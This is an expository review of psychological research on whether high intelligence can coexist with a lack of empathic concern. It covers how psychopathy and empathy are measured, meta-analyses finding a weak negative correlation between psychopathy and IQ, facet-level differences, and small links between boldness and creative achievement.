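# Intelligence and Empathic Concern: Whether High Ability Can Exist Without Caring About Others

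## What intelligence, empathy and psychopathy mean and how they are measured

Intelligence, as psychologists test it, is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems. Empathic concern is wanting another being's welfare for its own sake. People have long hoped that a mind able to understand others well enough will come to care about them, and feared that exceptional cleverness goes with coldness. Psychologists have studied the relationship between intelligence and concern mainly through psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and shallow emotion that usually comes with impulsive and antisocial conduct.

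Writers often conflate three questions about intelligence and concern for others. The first is whether high ability and a lack of concern can coexist in one person. The second is whether more intelligent people are, on average, less concerned about others. The third is about cause, and asks whether reasoning well leads a person to care, or whether not caring leaves a person free to think.

One well-documented person who is clearly intelligent and clearly unconcerned about others is enough to show that the two traits can coexist, however many intelligent people are kind. Showing a tendency requires samples in which researchers score everyone on both intelligence and concern, and the result can depend on whom they sample, since prisoners, students and hospital patients differ in much besides callousness. The claim that intelligence produces concern is the hardest to establish. A correlation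 is not enough, because a third factor, such as a stable childhood home, could raise both scores. Establishing the claim takes experiments, studies that follow people over years, a worked-out mechanism, or a philosophical argument that any good reasoner must end up caring. Such an argument would also rule out coexistence, so its defender has to say that the clever psychopath reasons badly somewhere.

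### Intelligence, and how to read a correlation

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory or pattern completion, tend to do well on the others. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind that overlap. An IQ score is an estimate of g. Test makers scale it so that the population averages 100 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115 and a little over 2 percent above 130.

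Personality researchers often rely on short tests. Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathy: Relations With Three Conceptions of Intelligence*, gave 1,257 American undergraduates the Shipley scale, a 60-item test in which students pick synonyms and then fill in the missing part of a series of words, letters or numbers. They also measured emotional intelligence, meaning the ability to monitor one's own and other people's emotions and use the information. General intelligence (g) is a better measure for studying whether intelligent people care about others, because emotional intelligence already includes some empathy and would therefore correlate with it partly by definition.

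A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score does not help predict the other along a straight line and either extreme means that it predicts the other exactly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. Pooled studies of psychopathy and intelligence report an r of about −.07, which gives a share of .0049, or about half a percent. Someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy therefore has a predicted IQ of about 99, and actual scores vary around that prediction almost as widely as they do in the whole population.

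If IQ and psychopathy both follow bell curves, about 48 percent of people with above-average psychopathy would have above-average IQs, compared with 50 percent if the traits were unrelated. Among people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, roughly 1.6 percent would have IQs over 130, compared with 2.3 percent of everyone. A correlation this weak hardly bears on whether high intelligence and psychopathy can occur in the same person. In a large sample it can still be statistically significant, which means only that it is reliably different from zero, not that it is large.

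### Three things that go by the name of empathy

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something that matches or responds to what the other person feels. Empathic concern is the wish that things go well for them. Not all researchers separate the three this way. *Nearsighted empathy*, a 2024 study of how empathy affects the perception of distance, follows the common practice of treating concern for others and the sharing of emotion as two parts of affective empathy. Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin (2017), in *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*, describe sympathy as an offshoot of empathy in which a person feels sorrow or concern without taking on the other's emotion.

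Batchelder and colleagues give the example of a friend who has lost all their money, and remark that an onlooker who reacted with pleasure would hardly be showing affective empathy. Suppose the friend confides in a loan shark, who sees exactly how frightened she is and sets his interest rate by it. He has excellent cognitive empathy but wishes her no good. Her brother shares her distress, can't bear it, and changes the subject for his own relief. A neighbour who is poor at reading people and feels no particular distress spends her Saturday going through the bank papers, because she wants her friend to be all right. Only the neighbour has plainly shown empathic concern. So a study finding that intelligent people are good at reading emotions does not show that they care about others.

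The most common questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has separate scales for perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress (the brother's reaction) and fantasy, the habit of putting oneself in the place of fictional characters. Its scores need careful interpretation. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, gave a shortened German version to 315 people from the community and 50 patients in a forensic hospital, which holds offenders for psychiatric treatment. They checked how consistent the items within each scale were, using a coefficient that runs up to 1 and for which .70 is the usual minimum. Empathic concern reached .72 in the community sample but .49 among the patients, the group in which one would most like to use the scale.

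People may also misjudge their own empathy. Batchelder and colleagues cite a study in which patients with narcissistic personality disorder rated their affective empathy higher than their performance on behavioural tasks warranted. A low score may also mean either that a person is unable to empathise or that they seldom try. Batchelder and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to empathise from the drive to do so, and designed their questionnaire to score the two separately. For example, an item that begins "I try to" measures drive.

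### The Psychopathy Checklist

The standard instrument for measuring psychopathy in prisons and forensic hospitals is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files, and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (definitely present), for a total between 0 and 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four facets, which pair up into two factors. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* lists them as follows.

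| Factor | Facet | Items | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Glib charm; grandiose self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation | 8 |
| 1 | Affective | No remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; refusal of responsibility | 8 |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; parasitic living; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked release; varied crimes | 10 |

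The two remaining items, on promiscuity and on many short marriages, count only toward the total.

The usual research cut-off for psychopathy is a score of 30, but this is not a natural boundary. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, a study of a treatment programme for sexual offenders, treats psychopathy as a matter of degree and notes that researchers who rate from files alone often use 25. Some researchers also propose 25 for Europe, according to *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young violent offenders in Sweden. Among the 262 young offenders in *Facets of Psychopathy*, 15.2 percent counted as psychopathic at 25 and 4.2 percent at 30.

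The way the checklist is scored also limits what we can learn from it about intelligence and concern. Factor 1, which covers charm and coldness, is worth at most 16 points and the two unassigned items at most 4, so nobody reaches the cut-off of 30 without at least 10 points for impulsive living and antisocial conduct. A brilliant, law-abiding surgeon who cared for nobody would not qualify. Someone could also score 0 on all four affective items and still total 32, though in practice scores on the items tend to rise together. People above the cut-off therefore have disorderly lives, and most are also callous. If their IQs differ from other people's, their disorderly lives may be the reason.

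One item on the PCL-R is "callous/lack of empathy". It is worth only 2 of the 40 points, but the affective facet that includes it is worth 8. The claim that psychopaths lack empathy is therefore partly true by definition, because raters count a lack of empathy toward the psychopathy score. The item does not specify which kind of empathy is missing. Raters work from an interview and a record of conduct, and a long record of hurting people looks much the same whether the offender failed to notice the victims' distress, noticed and felt nothing, or felt something and did not care. Laboratory tests can check for the deficit independently, and they have raised doubts about how complete it is. The PCL-R has no item for intelligence, so its scoring does not determine how high scorers will do on an IQ test.

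### Boldness, meanness, disinhibition and the self-report scales

*Psychopathy*, a Noba textbook chapter by the psychologist Christopher Patrick, describes a different model, the triarchic model, which he and two colleagues proposed in 2009. It has three dimensions. Boldness is social assurance, calm under stress and a taste for adventure. Meanness is deficient empathy, contempt for others and a readiness to exploit them. Disinhibition is impulsiveness and weak restraint, with hostility and trouble managing emotion. In this model, a person is psychopathic if they are high in disinhibition and also in boldness or meanness. Meanness is the dimension relevant to concern for others, and here too the definition includes a lack of empathy.

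Patrick leaves open whether a person high in boldness and meanness but low in disinhibition is a psychopath. His example is the ruthless executive in the film *Wall Street*. The answer depends on how the word is defined, but this type is the most interesting for studying intelligence and concern because such a person is cold without being reckless. The checklist is poorly designed to identify such people.

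Outside prisons, researchers mostly rely on self-report questionnaires. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure has 58 items, with one scale for each of the three dimensions. The revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory has 154 items and gives one score for fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and another for self-centred impulsivity, which is closer to disinhibition. It also has a coldheartedness scale that is largely independent of both. The short form of the Self-Report Psychopathy scale covers Hare's four facets with 29 statements rated from 1 to 5. *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness* (Kjærvik and Thomson, 2025) used this form with 419 adults in hospital with violent injuries. The paper quotes an affective item about not bothering to keep in touch with one's family and an interpersonal item about how easily "suckers" can be fooled.

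These instruments differ in how closely the parts of psychopathy are related. The PCL-R's two factors correlate at about .5, so they share about a quarter of their variation, while the two main factors of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory do not correlate at all. In Kjærvik and Thomson's sample, the affective and lifestyle facets correlated at .72, so they shared about half their variation. A single total score can therefore hide differences between the parts. If charm rose with IQ while callousness fell, the total might show no link to intelligence. Watts and colleagues think this explains some of the conflicting results in the field.

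Self-report scales also depend on honest answers from people whose traits include lying. But researchers can give them to students, employees and others whom prison psychologists would not interview, and highly intelligent people are easier to find in these groups. Many such studies score the "dark triad", which groups psychopathy with narcissism (grandiosity and a hunger for admiration) and Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation). All three traits involve using other people, but none is only a lack of concern for them.

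### Antisocial personality disorder is something else

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses, has no entry for psychopathy, and its nearest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder. According to Noba's chapter, the manual's first two editions followed the older clinical idea of psychopathy. The third, in 1980, replaced it with a list of behaviours that clinicians could agree on more reliably: fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then law-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adulthood. *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego and Widiger, 2014) traces the controversy since. Critics such as Hare objected that the new list largely left out charm, selfishness and shallow emotion.

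The behavioural definition covers far more people. *Cultivating conscience*, an article on the moral treatment of young offenders, gives rates of 2 to 3 percent in the general population and 47 percent among male prisoners. Few people who meet the definition are psychopathic by Hare's standard. *A prospective, longitudinal, study of men with borderline personality disorder* included 49 men with antisocial but not borderline personality disorder. About six of them (12 percent) scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and the average for all 49 was 15. An IQ study of people with the antisocial diagnosis therefore mostly covers people who break rules and provides little evidence about people who do not care about others.

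*Monitoring the emotional facial reactions of individuals with antisocial personality disorder* states that everyone with psychopathy has antisocial personality disorder, but not everyone with the disorder has psychopathy. This is plausible for offenders above the PCL-R cut-off, who can't reach it without points for conduct. It is wrong if psychopathy also includes cold, manipulative people who stay within the law, and the psychiatrist whose work shaped the modern idea of psychopathy described some patients with respectable careers.

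### Cleckley's "good intelligence"

Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who worked in a large mental hospital, published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. The "mask" was the appearance of perfect mental health, which he believed hid a deep emotional defect. He identified 16 features of psychopathy in his patients, including superficial charm and good "intelligence". In a passage that Watts and colleagues quote, he wrote that the psychopath is "often, if not usually, of superior intelligence when measured scientifically". Watts and colleagues read the quotation marks he put around "intelligence" in his list as a reminder that such people keep doing foolish things.

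Cleckley's evidence was clinical. In *Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, he describes a woman in her early twenties who showed high intelligence in psychological testing and in her studies. She stole from her family, lied calmly and well, ran up bills that put her father in serious difficulty, and showed little grief when a young man she considered her sweetheart died in a car accident. She also walked out of one good job after another for no reason anyone could find. If Cleckley judged her correctly, her case shows that high intelligence can exist with little concern for others. However, the article gives no test score, and its account of her feelings rests on one doctor's judgment.

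In *Cleckley's psychopaths* (2016), Crego and Widiger had raters score all 15 main cases in Cleckley's book. According to Watts and colleagues, the raters put 14 of the 15 at above-average to superior intelligence. The raters relied on Cleckley's own descriptions, so the result confirms that he portrayed his patients as bright but is not independent evidence that they were.

Cleckley's 15 chosen cases also cannot show whether psychopaths tend to be intelligent. Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann have argued that Cleckley's patients were largely educated people of average or high social standing. Other critics suspect that he wrote about his most striking patients, who may well have been the most intelligent. Either kind of selection would have filled his book with intelligent psychopaths even if intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated in the general population. *Intelligence and Psychopathy*,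 a study of verbal and non-verbal ability, adds that his typical patient does not seem to match the modern picture of a psychopath, which is based more on prisoners.

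## Psychopathy scores and intelligence test scores

Cleckley's 15 patients were too few to show whether psychopathic people tend to be intelligent. Psychologists have been collecting test scores to answer that question since the 1960s, but most of their samples were small and the results conflict. The best evidence now comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

### The "evil genius" and "compensatory" hypotheses

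*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) describes two rival accounts of how intelligence might be related to exploiting other people. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that gifted people are more likely than others to have exploitative personalities. People who lie to and use others lose friends, jobs and goodwill, and clever people may be better at avoiding those losses, so they benefit more from manipulation. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people turn to manipulation when they lack the ability to get ahead in socially approved ways. For example, someone who can't earn a good salary as an engineer may still be able to con people out of their savings.

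The evil genius hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, and the compensatory hypothesis predicts a negative one. Both are about manipulation, so the correlation should also be clearest for charm, lying and using other people. If the correlation is negative only because reckless people do badly on tests, the compensatory hypothesis would predict the right sign but explain it wrongly. Neither hypothesis is directly about concern for others, since a person can be indifferent to everyone without exploiting them.

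Crime alone could also produce a negative correlation. People with low test scores are more likely to offend, as are people high in psychopathy, and the Psychopathy Checklist gives points for offending. However, Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, gives reasons to expect no correlation. Most personality traits have little to do with intelligence, and people who try to deceive others in elaborate ways are not necessarily good at it.

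### Three meta-analyses

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all of them in the United States or Canada. They looked at all three dark triad traits and excluded prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children, because the psychologists who coined the term "dark triad" had meant it for the general population. The traits' average correlations with intelligence ranged from +.03 to −.05, and none was statistically significant. They concluded that neither hypothesis was correct. But by excluding prisoners they also excluded many of the most psychopathic people anyone has tested. They also could not analyse the parts of psychopathy separately, because too few of their studies reported them that way.

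Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, by contrast, included prisoners, patients, students, children and the general public. They found 105 correlations between psychopathy and intelligence. An earlier draft, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), gave the total sample for those correlations as 27,094 people. The average correlation was −.07, which is small but statistically significant.

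Verbal ability accounted for most of the link between psychopathy and intelligence. Psychopathy correlated at −.12 with verbal tests such as vocabulary and at −.05 with non-verbal tests such as pattern completion. Together, the two kinds of ability explained about 1 percent of the variation in psychopathy. Factor 1 of the checklist, which covers interpersonal and affective traits, had almost no correlation with overall intelligence (.01), while Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial traits, correlated at −.09.

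The same team also looked at diagnoses based on breaking rules. Antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, its counterpart in children and adolescents, each correlated with intelligence at −.13, according to the abstract of the published article, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019). These correlations are slightly stronger than the one for psychopathy, though the difference could be due to chance.

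Michels, the most recent of the three, was stricter about which studies to include. Researchers often compare a "psychopathic" group with a "non-psychopathic" one, and some set the cutoff according to how their own sample divides. Michels mostly accepted such comparisons only if the psychopathic group scored at least 30 on the checklist and the other group scored well below that. The intelligence tests also had to meet a minimum standard of reliability. Across 152 effects from 34,253 people, the average correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −.075, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.100 to −.050. Adding 32 of the excluded group comparisons, which averaged −.20, moved the correlation for general intelligence only to −.09. Narcissism and Machiavellianism each correlated with intelligence at about +.02, which was not significant.

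Michels searched the earlier reviews for studies, and the two analyses share much of their data, so the agreement between −.07 and −.075 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be. It does show that the result holds under different rules about what to include.

Results also differ widely between studies, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimated that chance accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation. Michels's figures give a rough estimate of how much the true correlation varies between populations. His confidence interval implies a standard error of about .013, and multiplying that by the square root of 152 gives a standard deviation between results of about .16. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .07 in studies of average size (225 people). Removing it leaves about .14, since .16² − .07² is roughly .14². The true correlation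 would then lie between about −.35 and +.20 in 95 percent of populations. So it would not be surprising to find a group whose more psychopathic members were somewhat more intelligent, or one where they were clearly less so.

No one has explained much of this variation. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −.19 in samples of women and −.03 in samples of men, and called their explanations for the difference speculative. Age, region, type of test and type of sample made no reliable difference to the overall correlation. Single studies of the other dark traits can also differ from the meta-analyses. In *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) tested 701 people and found that IQ correlated at −.20 with narcissism and −.24 with sadism, the enjoyment of hurting or humiliating others. They did not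 measure psychopathy and could not say why their correlations were so much larger than those in the meta-analyses.

### A correlation of −.32 in the raw data

Michels also ran a check that produced a very different number. O'Boyle and colleagues had suggested that moderate callousness might go with above-average intelligence even if extreme callousness did not. Published correlations capture only straight-line relationships, so Michels needed individual scores to test for a curve. He requested data from 90 suitable studies and received it from seven, covering 966 people.

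Within most of the seven data sets, psychopathy and IQ correlated at around −.1, as expected. When Michels combined the data sets, the correlation was −.32. At that strength, psychopathy would account for about 10 percent of the variation in IQ, compared with about half a percent at −.075. Curved models fitted barely better than a straight line, so there was no sign that IQ is highest at moderate levels of psychopathy.

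One possible explanation is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only part of a trait's range. If IQ falls slightly as psychopathy scores rise from 0 to 40, a study of only men scoring between 25 and 32 will show very little of that fall, because ordinary differences in IQ between the men will obscure it. Prison samples cluster toward the high end of psychopathy and student samples toward the low end. Michels suggests that each study may therefore have understated the correlation, and that combining them gave a more accurate estimate.

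Range restriction would have to be extreme to reduce the correlation from −.32 to −.1 on its own. When correlations are weak, a sample with half the spread of psychopathy scores shows about half the correlation. The standard deviation in each sample would therefore have to be about 2.4 points on a 40-point checklist, less than a third of the 8.1 points in the combined data. Prison samples vary far more. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, scored 811 men in American prisons and a secure treatment facility and found a standard deviation of 7.1. Michels also notes that when Watts and colleagues corrected for range restriction in their undergraduate study, their results hardly changed.

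The other explanation is that the seven samples differed in their averages. A correlation in combined data reflects both the relationship inside each sample and any tendency for samples with high average psychopathy to have low average IQ. If the correlation inside each sample is about −.1, it can account for at most a third of the −.32, and differences between the averages must account for the rest.

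The groups were very different and included serious juvenile offenders in an intensive treatment programme, female prisoners, young inmates in Germany, and sexual offenders whom the state of Illinois had committed to custody. Some researchers had used a shorter version of the checklist or a different intelligence test, and Michels converted their scores to a common scale. If one institution held highly psychopathic people with little schooling, or if one conversion was a few IQ points off, the combined correlation would grow, but the increase would not be evidence about psychopathy in general.

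But differences between samples don't prove that −.32 is wrong. The groups with the most psychopathic members may have had lower IQs because psychopathy and lower IQ go together. Seven pairs of averages are too few to show which explanation is right, and a single unusual sample could be responsible. Michels gives more weight to the main analysis, which includes more than 100 effects.

The smaller figure could be biased as well. Low intelligence and high psychopathy both make people more likely to end up in prison. Intelligent people who aren't psychopathic seldom do, so the intelligent people in prison will tend to be the more psychopathic ones. This would push the correlation among prisoners upward and could hide a negative correlation outside prison. If the effect were large, community samples should show a clearly more negative correlation than prison samples. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues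 found −.06 in the community and −.08 in prisons and similar institutions, so the effect probably isn't large.

Random error in tests also weakens correlations. Michels required a reliability of at least .60, where 1 means no random error. If every test had just met that minimum, the correlation between the underlying traits would be −.125 (−.075 divided by .60). The true figure for most populations is therefore probably around −.1, and −.32 is best treated as a pessimistic extreme. Settling the matter would take a large sample, representative of the whole population, in which everyone took the same tests.

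### How many highly psychopathic people have high IQs

These correlations can be used to estimate how many highly psychopathic people have a high IQ, assuming that IQ and psychopathy both follow bell curves and that the relationship between them is the same at every level. The most psychopathic 1 percent of the population is close to the share who would meet the checklist's cut-off, for which Rodriguez and colleagues cite an estimate of just under 1 percent. This group averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy. Multiplying 2.67 by the correlation gives the group's average IQ in standard deviations from the mean, each worth 15 points. A correlation of −.075 gives −0.2, or 3 IQ points below the mean. The share of the group with an IQ above 130 can then be calculated from a bell curve centered on that lower average.

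| Correlation | Average IQ of the most psychopathic 1% | Share of them with IQ above 130 | Number per million of the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.3% | 228 |
| −.075 | 97 | 1.4% | 137 |
| −.32 | 87 | 0.1% | 14 |

With a correlation of −.075, about 1 in 73 highly psychopathic people would have an IQ above 130, compared with 1 in 44 people in general. With a correlation of −.32, about 1 in 730 would. A country with 50 million adults would have about 7,000 highly psychopathic people with IQs above 130 in the first case and 700 in the second. Even at −.32, nearly one in five highly psychopathic people would have an IQ above 100.

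The assumptions are only approximately true. Psychopathic traits don't follow a bell curve in the general population, where most people have few of them and a small number have many. Nobody has tested enough people at the extremes to know whether the correlation is the same there, and the figure of 1 in 730 is especially sensitive to any difference. Applying −.32 to the general population also favors the pessimistic case, because that correlation comes from 966 people who were mostly offenders and had an average checklist score of 25.

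Studies of offenders include people with high scores on each trait. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated IQ for 642 of the men in their study. The estimates ranged from 66 to 137 and averaged 98.9, almost the same as the general population. The researchers had excluded men with an IQ below 65 or a reading level below fifth grade, which would have raised the average a little.

### Charm, callousness and impulsiveness

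Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also analysed the parts of psychopathy separately where they could. The first four rows below show the facets of the checklist and similar measures, and the last two come from questionnaires.

| Part of psychopathy | Correlation with overall IQ | 95% confidence interval | Number of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (charm, lying, manipulation) | +.14 | .00 to .28 | 11 |
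| Affective (callousness, no remorse) | −.16 | −.27 to −.05 | 12 |
| Lifestyle (impulsive, irresponsible) | −.05 | −.17 to .06 | 11 |
| Antisocial (early and varied offending) | −.12 | −.33 to .10 | 6 |
| Boldness or fearless dominance | +.15 | .05 to .24 | 6 |
| Meanness, disinhibition, impulsive antisociality | −.06 | −.12 to .00 | 6 |

Charming and manipulative people scored slightly higher on intelligence tests, and callous people scored slightly lower. These two sets of traits make up Factor 1, so their opposite correlations with IQ nearly cancel, which would explain why Factor 1 as a whole had no correlation with IQ. The affective facet, which covers callousness, is the part of the checklist closest to a lack of empathic concern. Its negative correlation with IQ is evidence against the idea that clever people are cold, but at −.16 it explains less than 3 percent of the variation in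 IQ.

The +.14 correlation between charm (the interpersonal facet) and overall intelligence is doubtful. Its confidence interval reaches zero, and the same facet correlated at −.03 with verbal tests and +.05 with non-verbal tests. An overall score can correlate slightly more strongly than either of its parts, but a gap this large is unlikely if all the figures come from the same people. The +.14 therefore probably reflects which studies reported which scores. Michels found no correlation between the interpersonal facet and intelligence. The negative correlation for callousness is better supported, because it also appeared in verbal tests (−.18) and non-verbal tests (−.12).

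These results fit neither hypothesis well. If less able people used manipulation to compensate, charm and manipulation should be associated with lower scores, but they aren't. The evil genius hypothesis fits the results for charm and boldness better, but a clever person who is charming and bold need not be callous, and callousness is associated with lower scores. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that Cleckley may have met charming patients and assumed that psychopaths in general were charming.

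A similar split appears in tests of executive function, the skills people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back automatic responses. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of such tests, found deficits in people with impulsive and antisocial traits but not in people with interpersonal and affective traits, who in some cases did better than others.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested this directly in their 811 men. In four tests, the men had to name as many words as possible beginning with a given letter, suppress an automatic verbal response, explain proverbs, and plan a sequence of moves to build a tower. Men with higher Factor 1 scores did better on the verbal tests but not on the tower. The interpersonal facet accounted for this association. For each additional point on that facet, which runs from 0 to 8, men scored about 0.45 points higher on the word test, where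 the standard deviation was 3.2.

Callousness was not linked to any such advantage. Men with higher affective scores did slightly worse on the word and proverb tests, although these results were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Men with higher antisocial scores did worse at suppressing responses and at proverbs. Together, all the facets and age explained less than 7 percent of the variation in scores on the word test and about 3 percent or less on the others.

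Rodriguez and colleagues had expected the verbal result, reasoning that glib talk and lying require quick speech and the ability to hold back the wrong words. Charming people may also become more fluent through practice, or fluent people may strike interviewers as more glib and so score higher on the facet. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a man's psychopathy score is based partly on an interview in which the interviewer also hears how well he talks.

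The result from Rodriguez and colleagues appears to conflict with the meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, in which Factor 1 had no significant correlation with verbal ability (−.04). Part of the difference is statistical. Men high on Factor 1 also tend to be high on Factor 2, which goes with poor verbal scores. Rodriguez and colleagues entered both factors into the same model, so they compared men with different Factor 1 scores and similar Factor 2 scores. A simple correlation does not adjust for Factor 2, so the lower verbal scores that go with Factor 2 can hide any verbal advantage that goes with Factor 1.

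The link between manipulation and language also appears outside prison. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Psychopathy and Intelligence* (2020), a study of 253 people who were not in institutions, those who scored higher on manipulation had larger vocabularies. Those who scored higher on egocentricity had smaller vocabularies and did worse on a non-verbal reasoning test.

None of this shows what causes what. People high in Factor 2 miss school because of truancy, suspension or prison, and since education raises IQ, the missed schooling may lower their scores. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues mention this, and also that some genes may both raise psychopathic traits and lower ability. They call for studies that follow people over time and account for genetic influences.

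Intelligence may matter more for how psychopathic people behave than for whether they are psychopathic. Watts and colleagues found some evidence that among undergraduates with strong psychopathic traits, the more intelligent ones behaved less antisocially. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite conflicting results from two other teams, one that found more violent offending among the more intelligent psychopathic individuals and another that found no relationship. If intelligence keeps some psychopathic people out of prison, studies of prisoners will miss them.

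### Who seems intelligent

The image of the brilliant psychopath may come partly from how people judge intelligence. *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) reviews earlier work in which jurors who saw a murderer as psychopathic also tended to see him as intelligent, and members of the public believed that psychopaths have superior intelligence. However, people did not rate highly psychopathic individuals as especially intelligent or unintelligent when they met them face to face.

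Silverio and colleagues ran an experiment with 458 people, 384 of them women. Each read 12 short descriptions of fictional people of the opposite sex. Three characters were high in primary psychopathy (callous and unemotional), three were low in it, three were high in secondary psychopathy (impulsive and risk-taking), and three were low in that. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely each character was to have a high IQ and how likely they were to have been to university. The researchers combined the two ratings into one score.

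Readers gave the impulsive characters the lowest intelligence ratings. They rated the callous characters higher, but below both low-psychopathy types, so they did not take coldness as a sign of intelligence. The characters low in impulsivity received the highest ratings. This matches the test scores fairly well, since the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy is associated with lower intelligence.

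The experiment is a limited test of the popular image. Readers judged a written summary without hearing the person talk, so charm and fluency could have little influence on them. Asking about university also brings in assumptions about class and conduct. Readers may doubt that someone who takes drugs and gambles went to university, however clever that person is.

After reading the descriptions, participants filled in a psychopathy questionnaire, and those who scored higher on it gave the callous characters higher ratings for intelligence. Michels cites studies that found a similar mistake among narcissists, who rated their own intelligence highly and overstated it more than other people did, although their narcissism was unrelated to their IQ test scores.

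## Creativity, careers and case histories

People usually imagine brilliant, heartless figures as artists, inventors or chief executives, whose IQs are rarely known. Intelligence tests leave out much of what people mean by brilliance, such as having original ideas and persuading others to back them. Callousness could therefore go with achievement even though psychopathy has a weak negative correlation with IQ. In creative work and careers, psychologists have found small links between psychopathic traits and achievement, mostly involving boldness, the confident side of psychopathy in the triarchic model.

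### Boldness and creative achievement

Creative people often have socially undesirable traits. Galang (2010), in *The prosocial psychopath*, proposed an explanation based on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and reward. In this model, the processes that make thinking flexible also loosen emotional restraint, so antisocial traits can appear as a by-product of creativity. If so, creative people should resemble psychopaths in their readiness to take risks and their weak bodily reactions to danger.

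Galang, Castelo and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the prosocial psychopath model of the creative personality*, tested the model in three studies. According to Hooton's (2016) *Being creative goes hand-in-hand with being a psychopath, study claims*, 503 people were surveyed. They filled in a dark triad questionnaire and reported their achievements in ten fields, which included music, dance, architecture and humour, according to Electric Literature's *If You're a Writer You May Be a Psychopath*. Only achievement in humour consistently rose with all three dark traits. Across the first two studies, boldness was the psychopathic trait associated with creative achievement.

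In the third study, participants played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. Electrodes recorded how much they sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. Those whose arousal fluctuated less did better on one of two tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

Galang and colleagues argue that boldness is "integral to some creative personalities", while the antisocial conduct that goes with meanness and disinhibition only happens to coincide with creativity. They think emotional disinhibition plays a part in the creative process itself. For example, a comedian who isn't afraid of silence can try stranger jokes, whether or not she cares about her audience.

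Galang's *Revisiting the Role of Risk Aversion and Latent Inhibition* (2016) replicated the boldness result in a second sample, but not the laboratory result. A survey of 249 undergraduates in Manila found a link between boldness and achievement almost exactly as strong as before. In a new laboratory study of 139 students, arousal during the card game no longer predicted creativity, and bolder students showed more arousal, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Galang suspects that a three-second wait before each result made players excited about winning, so that the game no longer measured their reaction to risk.

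Galang then pooled the data from three of the samples, which included 620 people. Boldness explained 1.6 percent of the variation in creative achievement, a correlation of about .13. A U-shaped curve fitted better than a straight line, with the lowest achievement near the middle of the boldness scale. This result doesn't fit well with the theory, which predicts that timid people achieve the least.

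In a master's thesis, *Are Boldness and Risk-Taking the Common Threads Between Creativity and Psychopathy?*, Madjd Taymoori (2020) found nearly the opposite. Creative achievement was unrelated to boldness but correlated with the affective and antisocial traits of psychopathy. The thesis measured boldness by asking people how close they felt to a fictional character, which may explain the different result for boldness. The correlation with affective traits is harder to dismiss because those traits include callousness, but it is a single result from one online sample.

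### Self-reports and performance tests

All of these achievement scores came from people describing themselves. *Creativity and the Dark Triad* (Lebuda, Figura and Karwowski, 2021) pooled studies that used many different measures, with 20 to 25 studies for each dark trait. Some studies asked people about their creative activities, achievements or talent, while others set a task, such as listing as many uses as possible for an umbrella. Sandy Michels (not the Michels who pooled the IQ studies) reports in *Relationships between the Dark Triad Personalities (Psychopathy, Narcissism, and Machiavellianism) and Creativity* that all the correlations were fairly small.

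| Trait | Creativity overall | Self-reported creativity | Performance on creative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Positive | Positive | Positive, but weaker |
| Machiavellianism | Positive | Positive | No relationship |
| Psychopathy | No relationship | Positive | No relationship |

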